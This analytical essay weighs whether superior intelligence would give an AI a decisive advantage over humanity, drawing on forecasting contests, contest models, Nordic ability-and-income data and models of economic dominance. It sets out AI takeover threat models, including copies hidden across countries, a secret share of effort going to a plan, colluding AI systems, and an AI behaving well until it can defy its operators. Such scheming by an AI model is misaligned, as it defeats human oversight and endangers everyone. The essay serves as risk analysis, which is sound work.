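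Even a lasting tie wouldn't prove that people are near the limit, because both sides could be far from it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable social events are, but notes that nobody knows where it is. The midterms suggest that not all human forecasters had reached it. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that the final published chances of a Democratic Senate ranged from 50% to 82%. These forecasters had much the same polls, so they would have given similar odds if they had all been close to the limit. The Democrats' victory doesn't show which forecast was best, because a 50% forecast is also consistent with a win.

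These tests cover too short a period to confirm Barak and Edelman's claim about long-range strategy. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but most of the questions settled so far had the shortest horizons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers it an open question whether accuracy on short, precise questions carries over to long, vague ones.

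### Luck in one contest and in many

Chance affects contests as well as forecasts. In the ratio form, more luck in a single contest means a lower decisiveness exponent m. But luck tends to even out over many contests, which makes a small advantage count for more. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent rounds, and whoever wins the most rounds wins the series. The stronger side wins 55.55 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. It needs 51, which is about one standard deviation below average, so it wins the series about 84% of the time.

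| Rounds in the series | Chance of winning the series with 51% per round | With 55% per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% |

We can express the same change as a rise in m. If the 55% comes from having twice the opponent's input, m is about 0.29 for a single round. To get 84% from the same advantage in a single contest, m would have to be about 2.4.

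It can take many questions to tell which of two forecasters is more skilled. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that a forecaster with a large random error would still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots, and that bots held half of the top ten places. Because the Cup has only about 50 questions a season, these standings are weak evidence that the leading bot is better than the best people.

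Real decisions are often not independent, because the same events affect many of them. Suppose a party must win a majority of 101 districts and has a 55% chance in each. If the results were independent, it would win a majority 84% of the time. But suppose the national mood is equally likely to be good, which gives the party a 65% chance in every district, or bad, which gives it 45%. Its average chance per district is still 55%, but its chance of winning a majority falls to 58%. The party almost always wins a majority when the mood is good, but a bad mood lowers its chances in every district at once, and it then wins a majority only 16% of the time.

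*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) suggests that using AI replaces the scattered errors of individual people with systematic errors of the model. This matters for an AI that runs as many copies. A hundred generals might misjudge an enemy in different ways, so that some of their mistakes would cancel out, whereas a hundred copies of one AI might all make the same mistake. The battles the copies planned would then tend to be won or lost together.

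Results can also carry over from one round to the next. Suppose two sides have 100 units of resources between them, the loser of each round gives the winner one unit, and play continues until one side has none. A side that wins 55% of rounds wins everything 87% of the time if it starts with 10 units against its opponent's 90. If it starts with 1 unit, it succeeds only 18% of the time, because a loss in the first round eliminates it. An AI whose operators would shut it down after one failed attempt is closer to the second position. An opponent with 90 units also has good reason to refuse a series of small fights and stake everything on one big one.

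### Prediction and control

An agent can often control something it can't predict. Suppose random winds push a boat about 1 kilometre off course every hour. If nobody steers, the boat is typically about 10 kilometres off course after 100 hours. If a navigator checks its position and steers back every hour, it stays within a kilometre or so of its route, and the navigator never needs to forecast the wind. The example is a good reply to the first step of Barak and Edelman's argument, because steering requires only a short-range prediction of what the rudder will do.

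Forecasting tournaments don't measure this ability, since forecasters aren't supposed to influence the events they predict. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes forecasting bots, points out that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less likely. An AI that predicts elections no better than people do could still be better than them at helping a candidate win. How much better would depend partly on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are also right about persuasion.

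To control the boat, the navigator needs a rudder strong enough to overcome the wind, quick information about the boat's position, and nobody else pulling the wheel the other way. An AI that already ran a country's factories and police would have much more power to correct its course than one confined to a laboratory. The reply therefore does more to explain how an AI could keep power than how it could first gain it.

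Keeping options open is another way to cope with an unpredictable future. An AI that couldn't predict which government would discover it first could keep copies in several countries. This requires little foresight, but each extra copy uses computing power and makes the AI more likely to be discovered.

An agent can revise a plan as it goes. Chess engines work out a new plan after every move, and an agent that revised its plan every month would make 120 short-range decisions in ten years. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be at its best over fairly short horizons, so a series of such decisions could give it a long-range advantage without any long-range predictions. Their argument is much stronger against an elaborate scheme that has to run for years before it produces results.

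However, someone who plans a month at a time still has to decide what to aim for that month. A company can cut prices to gain customers or raise them to increase profits, and the right choice may depend on what the market looks like in five years. Barak and Edelman note that successful executives' instincts often concern this kind of priority. The choice is easier for an AI seeking power, because money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future. It is harder when a step can't be undone. An AI can revise its plans as often as it likes while it seems obedient, but once it openly defies its operators, it can't regain their trust.

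Another reader of their essay objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage over people. That is true, but the AI must also recognise the plan before trying it, and unpredictability makes this difficult. The AI can try many plans if failed attempts use few resources and stay secret, but if the first failure exposes it, one excellent plan among a thousand bad ones doesn't help much.

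The AI's rivals face the same unpredictable world, and luck makes a contest more even only when it affects the two sides differently. A storm that delays both armies by a day leaves the odds about the same, but a storm that sinks one side's fleet can reverse them. So the better planner might still usually win some contests in a future that nobody can forecast. When luck affects each side separately, a small advantage may still decide a long series of independent contests, but a side with a 55% chance of winning a single war has a 45% chance of losing it. This kind of luck can help an AI that starts much weaker than its opponents, because it lowers m, which brings the odds closer to even.

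## Compared with whom: one person, a society, or people with AI tools

An AI's chance of winning depends on its opponent. A modern chess engine beats any unaided person almost every time, but when both players have engines, as in correspondence chess, nearly every game ends in a draw. Any figure for the return to intelligence therefore needs a stated comparison, such as a clever person against other people, one mind against a whole society, or an AI against people who have AI of their own.

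### Ability and leadership in Sweden

Much of the evidence on whether intelligence brings power comes from comparing people with one another. Sweden has unusually good records because its army used to test nearly every young man at 18 or 19. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The cognitive test covered problem-solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical comprehension. Scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership potential on another nine-point scale. The table shows averages for 2011.

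| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Earnings (thousands of kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
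| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

In Sweden, mayors scored about 0.6 standard deviations above the average man, chief executives of large companies 0.8, and doctors 1.2. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors, and the mayors lead municipalities that together spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

Ability did help people into office. Average ability scores rose at each step from unsuccessful council candidates to members of parliament. Elected politicians also scored higher than their siblings, and this gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population, so growing up in a favoured family can't explain most of their advantage.

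Barak and Edelman use this table to support their view that intelligence matters less in long-range strategy. The jobs they think require the longest horizons, such as running a company or a city, pay more but seem to demand less cognitive ability. However, the averages show who gets each job, not how much ability improves the work. Medical schools choose students largely by grades, while voters and company boards look for other qualities. The table would look the same even if a mayor who scored 9 governed far better than one who scored 5.

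Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, studied nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% of the population on a combined measure of cognitive ability, other psychological traits and height. On cognitive ability alone, the median was only in the top 17%, according to Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful*. An earlier version of the study (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2014) put the same executives in the top 0.2% for pay. In a population of a million, 50,000 people are in the top 5% for these traits and 2,000 are in the top 0.2% for pay, so something else must largely determine which of the 50,000 get the best-paid jobs.

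The later version concludes that the traits seem "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. Personal preference may explain some of the remaining difference. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggest that many of the cleverest people don't want a chief executive's stress and uncertainty, even for the money.

### Ability and income

Ability and income are less clearly related at the very top. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the test scores and wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. The study covered only cognitive skills and only Swedish men (University of Amsterdam, 2023).

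Similar records from Finland show no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th were at about the 68th, and those at the very top were at the 80th. Average ability therefore rose faster near the top. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look almost identical.

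Terviö couldn't explain the difference. The two countries may separate wages from investment income differently, which would matter most for the rich. Sweden also tested men before military service, so its data include men who never served, while Finland tested only men who served. But more than 85% of Finland's top earners had served, and the rest would need extraordinary scores to flatten the curve.

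A later study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the same steepening in Norway. It used records of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024). Some high-scoring men earned very little, but almost no one with the lowest scores became a top earner. The Swedish plateau is therefore weak evidence for a general rule that ability stops mattering at the top.

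All these results give the average ability of people at each income, which is different from the average income of people at each ability. Suppose 4,000 men in a group of 100,000 have the highest test score, and 0.5% of them become chief executives, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The group then produces 20 chief executives with the highest score and 96 without it. So 83% of the chief executives lack the highest score, even though men with that score are five times as likely to become one. When Terviö used the Finnish data to calculate average earnings at each level of ability, they rose with ability at every level, and rose faster near the top.

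The tests also can't show what happens at the extremes of ability. In Sweden, the top 4% of men all get the highest score, 9, so a man who is one in 25 gets the same score as a man who is one in a million. Terviö got much the same curve using a finer score, but no test can separate people who answer every question correctly.

### What follows about power

Grace infers from evidence of this kind that intelligence doesn't overwhelm other advantages. She cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Writers and comedians often get rich by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, seldom do. She also notes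 that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being much cleverer.

Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might have few of them. Grace argues that to expect an AI to take over anyway, we need a reason to think the smarter side's share of control will keep growing even when the other side starts with more of everything else, and she doesn't know of one.

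Her evidence gives good reason to doubt that clever people automatically end up in charge. But most clever people aren't trying to rule anyone. Many become doctors, and we can't tell from a doctor's score how that doctor would have done in a struggle for power.

Earnings also measure only what a person is paid, and in a shared economy most of the benefit of a good idea goes to others. A chemist who invents a drug that saves a million lives may get only a salary and a bonus. Other outcomes depend much more on ability than earnings do. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

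The data also hold the rules of that economy fixed. A clever bank employee may know how to rob the bank, but the police, the courts and the other employees are a strong deterrent. Salaries therefore measure what intelligence earns for people who mostly obey the law, not how often a far more capable agent would win against people if it ignored the law and could avoid being caught. Records of human careers also contain almost no contests as unequal as the ones that worry people about AI, because human rivals, such as two candidates for mayor, tend to have fairly similar ability.

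### Is the human range narrow?

That last point leads to a common objection to Grace's argument. If all people are nearly identical in ability compared with what an AI could be, then differences in their success can't show how much ability matters. Similarly, you couldn't find out whether height helps in basketball by studying players whose heights are all within a centimetre of one another.

Grace replies that the human range is often wide, and uses chess as an example. By her rough figures, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the distance from random moves to amateur play is between 400 and 2,800 points. A 2,000-point lead implies odds of 100,000 to 1 in the stronger player's favor. Computers also took decades to cross this range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s but not beating the world champion until 1997.

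This answers the claim that people are nearly identical, at least in chess, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. Grace compares the range of human ability with the range below it, while AI's advantage depends on the range above the best people. The engine that titotal played is rated roughly 700 points above the best human players, which predicts a score of about 98% against them, and nobody knows how much higher ratings could go.

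Chess skill also depends heavily on practice. A grandmaster and a beginner may differ by tens of thousands of hours of study, so the spread of ratings overstates the spread of general ability. Timings also differ by subject. In mathematics, AI went from grade-school problems to Navier–Stokes in about three years, compared with four decades in chess, though companies were also increasing the computing power of their models very quickly.

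If people differ widely in ability, that would support Grace's reading of the income data, because large differences in ability would be producing only modest differences in pay. But in chess, equally large differences decide nearly every game. This suggests that the return to ability depends on the contest and on how much besides ability the participants can bring to it.

### One mind against a society

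Comparing people within one society leaves out the power they all get from living in it. Grace imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence, because he has inherited the discoveries of billions of people and can cooperate with strangers through banks and the internet.

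Barak and Edelman also argue that Newton had an advantage over Archimedes because he was born later and had more discoveries to build on, not because he had a better brain. They credit the scientific revolution with increasing the world's economic output about 10,000-fold, even though people's brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers.

Bob is about as intelligent as Alice, or slightly less so, but lives in a richer society, so comparing them measures the return to living in that society. To measure the return to intelligence, we would compare Alice with her neighbours and Bob with a modern genius. Suppose, for illustration, that an average Stone Age person can obtain 1 unit of goods, Alice 2, Bob 1,000 and the modern genius 1,100. Greater intelligence then doubles what a person can obtain in the Stone Age and adds only 10% in the modern society, but the modern gain is 100 times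 as large in units of goods. Which society has the higher return to intelligence therefore depends on whether we count proportions or amounts.

An AI wouldn't start where Alice did, because it can learn much of what humanity knows by reading. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating with one another. They might still lack knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the know-how built into a factory's machines. Bob would be much less powerful if no shop would serve him, and AI systems would likewise depend on people for what Grace calls affordances, such as a job, a bank account, legal rights or a place in government.

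### What one AI could add

Grace argues that an AI twice as clever as any person wouldn't get technology twice as good as ours, because no single person produces our technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI that contributed as much as ten of those workers would have increased the workforce by 0.01%.

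This reasoning works when contributions add up, but it fails when a task depends on the best single mind. Grace gives the example of a mathematical problem at difficulty level 10 in a world where the best mathematicians can solve only level 9. A thousand such mathematicians may not be able to solve it together, so the first AI to reach level 10 could surpass society at this task while being only slightly better than the best person. AI's recent solutions to famous open problems suggest such tasks are fairly common in mathematics.

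A bid for power probably involves both kinds of task. Finding a flaw in a security system may take one exceptional insight, but making enough weapons to fight a war takes many workers. Many of the people in the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and brilliance could not have replaced their labor.

### Millions of copies

Many copies of an AI could form something like a society, dividing up work, sharing discoveries and building on them. For this reason, Grace thinks the total amount of thinking that AI systems do matters more than how clever any one of them is. AI systems probably couldn't take over the world if their combined thinking only slightly exceeded what von Neumann could do, but they probably could if it equalled that of a million modern civilisations.

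However, only the thinking that AI systems direct at taking power contributes to a takeover. Much of their thinking may serve no goal of their own, and most of the rest may go to the work that people gave them. Greenblatt guessed that AI labour would be equivalent to 4 billion workers at the end of the first year of automated AI research. If 1% of that effort went into a secret plan, the plan would have the equivalent of 40 million workers, 400 times as many as the Manhattan Project. If the share were one in 100,000, it would have 40,000. People who monitor AI systems could therefore greatly reduce the danger without making any of them less intelligent, provided they could tell what the systems were working on.

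Where the products of AI's work go also matters. Grace expects AI companies to sell most of them, which would add to the knowledge and wealth that everyone shares, though the income would go to the owners. She sees no more reason for a moderately superhuman AI to build up a private stock of technology than for a household to do so, since both gain more by trading. The comparison is weaker for millions of copies of an AI. A family can't make its own computer chips, but a large enough group of AI systems that controlled factories might eventually do without the rest of the economy.

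Corporations are agents that can already do far more than any one person. Grace points out that they pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and cause harm, but haven't taken over the world. If the usual argument for AI takeover implies that corporations should have taken over too, the argument is missing something. One likely reason they haven't is that they consist of people, who leak secrets, disobey orders and leave for other jobs. A company also can't copy its best employee 10,000 times. Copies of one AI might cooperate much more closely than employees do, so the record of corporations is reassuring mainly about AI systems that don't cooperate that closely.

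### Opponents with AI tools

Society's abilities aren't fixed either, because people will have AI too. In chess, people play engines without help, but in a struggle with a hostile AI they could use every available tool. Barak and Edelman therefore think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people using AI tools that have only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of code that people can test.

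Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and in the other AI does everything. The human's advisers can simulate the effects of a decision and explain their suggestions in terms the human can judge, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase market share. The all-AI firm has the same kinds of engineers, so its only advantage is in long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman expect that advantage to be small because the distant future is hard to predict.

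Grace calls human-level ability "a moving target" for the same reason. An AI that made art by itself would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She still sees some advantages for an AI that acts by itself:

- it might have abilities that no one can build into a mere tool;
- it can keep the final goal in mind at every step, while a tool sees only its own part of the job;
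- it can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool.

She compares the last of these to mental arithmetic. Someone who can do it will find supermarket bargains that others miss, but has no real advantage when buying a house, because anyone will use a calculator for that. On this view, people with tools would do worst in fast-moving situations such as cyberattacks and might keep up in slower work such as developing a new technology.

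A ratio-form contest shows how much tools could matter. Suppose an AI and its human opponents have equal resources, and the AI's planning makes each unit of its resources ten times as effective as one used by unaided people. If m is 1, the AI wins 91% of the time. If tools make people's resources five times as effective, the AI's advantage falls to 2 to 1 and it wins 67% of the time. If people also have ten times as many resources as the AI, it wins only 17% of the time. With m = 3, the AI's chances in the three cases are 99.9%, 89% and 0.8%.

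These figures assume that the tools work for the people who use them. If people had ten times the resources but the AI disabled all their tools, its chances would return to even. If it got the tools to help it, its chances would be better still. Tools with only short-term goals would have less reason to help it, which is why Barak and Edelman consider them safer. But companies now sell AI models that work through long projects by themselves, and it is harder to be sure that these models have no goals beyond the task.

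Tools can also strengthen defences before any conflict starts. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people write much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Such software would protect against human criminals as well as hostile AI, so governments and companies would have a reason to pay for it even if they doubted that an AI would ever attack.

### Will AI eventually be capable enough?

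Grace's argument is mainly about AI systems somewhat more capable than the best people. Her critics reply that developers will keep building more capable ones. People have some very hard goals, such as preventing all disease, and competition makes other goals harder over time. An AI that places political advertisements might be enough to win an election today, but once the other party has one too, winning takes a better AI. If developers keep improving AI, some system will eventually be able to overpower humanity, even if the first superhuman ones can't.

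This could happen without anyone choosing it. Companies would presumably not release an AI they knew would seize power, but they find most faults by trying a system and fixing what goes wrong. This method fails if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop obeying, or learns to produce results that only look good to the people checking them.

The capability needed for a takeover probably changes over time, but the reply treats it as fixed. An AI that could have taken over the world of 2022 might fail against a later world with better security, more experience of controlling AI, and trusted AI systems that watch the others. By the same reasoning, improving weapons would eventually let a single soldier conquer the world. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men and gained many local allies, and a smaller force with modern weapons could probably defeat the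 same empire. Yet no soldier today can conquer even a small city alone, because the defenders have modern weapons too.

Whether the threshold rises fast enough depends on how far trusted AI lags behind the newest AI. Suppose people's greater resources let them hold off an AI up to four times as capable as the best one they trust. The table shows the ratio of the newest AI's capability to that of the best trusted AI, for different lags and rates of progress.

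| Time for capability to double | Trusted AI is 6 months behind | 1 year behind | 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

If capability doubles every year, people whose trusted AI is a year behind stay safe however capable AI becomes. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every three months, the same lag leaves them facing an AI 16 times as capable as their own. The moving threshold is therefore a good answer to the claim that takeover must eventually become possible, but not if AI research suddenly accelerates while safety checks still take a year.

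Defenders also have to succeed every time. If the chance of a takeover is 1% every year, they have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. But a threat that never disappears doesn't make a takeover inevitable. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year as defenders learn, the total risk over all future years is about 2%.

The analogy with soldiers assumes that the AI systems people use for defense won't join the attack. AI systems might conspire against people, particularly if they are copies of one another and have the same goals. Human coups often fail because the plotters can't trust one another, since someone willing to betray the government may also betray the plot. AI systems with different goals could face the same problem, and an AI looking for allies would have to reveal its plan to systems that might report it.

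## Which measure bears on decisive power

A decisive strategic advantage has to be large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The holder must therefore be able to win control of territory, weapons and factories from people who want to keep them. Of the measures covered so far, win probability comes closest to describing this ability. But an AI's chance of winning depends on the conditions of the contest, so a useful estimate has to state:

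- how many resources the AI starts with, compared with its opponents;
- whether the opponents act together;
- what AI systems the opponents have;
- how long the AI has before they stop it or catch up.

A measure of decisive power must also state what counts as winning. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes that an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because a weapon that is decisive for one actor may be useless to another. A democracy wouldn't release a disease that killed 99% of humanity, but a terrorist group whose members were immune might.

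An AI could do enormous harm without passing this test. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that a rebellious AI might want only to act more freely and to defend itself against stronger AI systems. Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" to mean an advantage large enough to threaten society with catastrophe, such as hundreds of millions of deaths.

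The time available depends on who is trying to take control. Pimpale asks whether an employee who had secret control of a powerful AI for a few hours could use it to dominate the world, or whether it would take a military coup that held the AI for several days. An AI may also be able to do more than its opponents in the same amount of time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress in a decade, with people thinking no faster than before. They compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help people keep up, but many institutions have fixed schedules. In 2020, for example, American regulators met to consider a COVID vaccine almost a month after its makers announced the trial results.

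### Why payoff and marginal return don't settle the matter

An AI with a huge absolute payoff may have no more power over its opponents than before. Suppose it advises every government and company, and world output triples. If its own resources also triple, the ratio of its resources to its opponents' stays the same, and so do its odds in any contest that follows the ratio form. Another AI might produce nothing of value but gain power over its opponents by finding a flaw that lets it take over an army's communications.

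The marginal return can be equally uninformative. In a ratio-form contest with m = 1, a side with a thousandth of its opponent's strength wins 0.1% of the time, and doubling its strength raises this to 0.2%. A side with a thousand times its opponent's strength wins 99.9% of the time, and doubling raises this to 99.95%. Both gains are a tenth of a percentage point or less, so a small marginal return doesn't distinguish a side that is almost sure to lose from one that is almost sure to win.

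### Starting with a thousandth of the resources

Suppose strength is decision quality multiplied by resources (a = 1). An AI that has a thousandth of its opponents' resources but makes decisions 2,000 times as good is then twice as strong as they are. The table shows its chance of winning, and what happens if its opponents get better tools or if quality matters less.

| Conditions | AI's strength compared with its opponents' | Chance of winning, m = 1 | Chance of winning, m = 3 |
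|---|---|---|---|
| United opponents without AI | 2 to 1 | 67% | 89% |
| United opponents whose AI tools make their decisions 4 times as good | 1 to 2 | 33% | 11% |
| United opponents without AI, and a = 0.5 | 1 to 22 | 4% | 0.01% |

The figure of 2,000 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quality of an AI's decisions on this scale. But the table shows that people who agreed on the figure could still disagree about whether the AI would probably win.

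Now suppose ten countries split the opponents' resources equally, have no AI tools, and fight the AI one at a time. With a = 1, the AI is 20 times as strong as each of them, but it has to win ten wars. If m is 3, it wins them all 99.9% of the time. If m is 1, it wins each war 95% of the time and all ten only 61% of the time, slightly worse than its chance against all ten together.

These figures assume that the AI gains nothing from its victories. If it can use captured resources as effectively as its own, its chance of winning all ten wars with m = 1 rises to about 95%. After the first victory, it has 101 times the resources it started with, so the first war is by far the most dangerous for the AI. A country that stays out of that war to save its strength may give up its best chance of survival.

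### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Absolute payoff matters for power when an agent can turn what it produces into resources for a contest. A country that used AI to become much richer than its rivals could buy more weapons, computers and allies, or become so dominant economically that it didn't need to fight.

Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is twice as rich as another stays twice as rich if both grow at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI and robots did all the work, so that each economy could turn its output into more workers and grow faster as it got bigger. In its simplest formula, output after t years is

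Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01. After 40 years, their outputs are 10 and 1.7, and after 49 years, they are 100 and 2. The richer country's output would become infinite in year 50, so the formula can hold only until physical limits slow growth.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, and it would need to start with more than half to outgrow a trading bloc of everyone else. Forethought considers it plausible that the United States could reach that share, because a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would give it about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

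The more serious obstacle to the leading country outgrowing the rest of the world is that other countries can copy its technology instead of inventing their own. American AI companies would earn a lot by advising factories in Germany, for example, but the new robots would then be in Germany. If the American government blocked such sales, the country would be poorer in the short run but have a larger share of the world's future output. The government would therefore have to choose between absolute payoff and relative power. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

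Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack to prevent this. A comment on the LessWrong version argues that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. That is a big condition for a small nation, which would have to hide its growth, deter its rivals or defend itself. Its chance of success therefore still depends on a contest with other countries.

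### RAND's model of economic dominance

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI grows and when it fades. A country or bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that a rival can't restore the balance in time by changing its policies. Sytsma distinguishes this from military or political domination.

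The model has a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers at every task. It tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality and 4.6 means that the leader has 100 times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

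dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a temporary head start. The λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks, for instance because the follower copies the leader, and a positive λ₁ means better AI helps the leader build still better AI. The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), a hardware shortage limits use (τ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The income gap, y, depends on technology, use and capital. If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly at the same cost of capital in both blocs, y equals x + z.

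A lead can grow even if each gap would shrink by itself. When hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λ₁λ₂. In one of Sytsma's examples, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. If β and ρ were both 0.1, βρ would be 0.01 and the lead would fade.

A hardware shortage slows the leader but may not stop its lead from growing, because the leader can use its higher income to build more hardware. If investment responds quickly, the lead still grows when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ and λ₃ both at −0.2, β at 0.9 and μ at 0.1, βμ is 0.09 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.02, so the lead keeps growing.

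Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different values for these numbers and with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. Nobody has measured β or ρ for this kind of AI, so the simulations drew them evenly from 0 to 1. The main lesson is how much the results depend on λ₁, which the simulations drew evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, making it positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 cases. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. So the leader reached that gap in nearly 80% of the cases where better technology widened its own lead, and in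 only about 5% of the others.

The sign of λ₁ also determines how long the follower can wait before acting. Sytsma tested a strong package of measures, including controls on advanced chips and supply chains, that began once the leader had five times the follower's income. Where λ₁ was negative, the measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. Where λ₁ was positive, they succeeded in only 12%, or about 25% if they began earlier.

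To get from income to power, we need assumptions that Sytsma leaves open. If both sides spend the same share of their income on a ratio-form contest with m = 1, a 100-fold lead in income gives the leader a 99% chance of winning. If the leader spends 1% of its income and the follower 20%, the leader outspends the follower by only 5 to 1 and its chance falls to 83%. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI systems do what their operators want. It therefore describes how a country could become dominant through AI, and would apply to a hostile AI only after that AI controlled something like a country's economy.

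### Brilliant plans against prepared defenders

An AI, or a country that controls one, might instead try to win by force while it is still poorer than its opponents. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an analysis for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) expects this to be hard. Weisiger accepts that AI would help a military make better and faster decisions but argues that these would rarely bring easy victories over an advanced opponent.

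A good opponent limits what planning can achieve by being deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an army can attack along either of two roads and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfect planner will run into the guards half the time. Weisiger points out that Germany's defeat of France in 1940, a famous case of one side outwitting the other, was a gamble. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. An AI might find the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still fail.

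However, an intelligent attacker can do more than choose between two known roads. If the attacker finds a third and the defender guards one of the three at random, the attack gets through two thirds of the time. If the defender doesn't know about the third road, an attack along it always gets through. An attack also always gets through if the attacker can read the order telling the guards where to go. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence only when the defender knows the attacker's options and can keep its own choice secret.

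An AI might also plan further ahead than its opponents can. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe military traps that look attractive unless you think far enough ahead. For example, a change to an army's supply routes might look good for seven decisions and prove disastrous at the eighth. A commander who can reliably plan six decisions ahead would fall into the trap. Improving to seven wouldn't help, but improving to eight would remove the danger completely. Returns to better planning can therefore come in jumps, so a small gain from the last improvement is no evidence that the gain from the next will be small.

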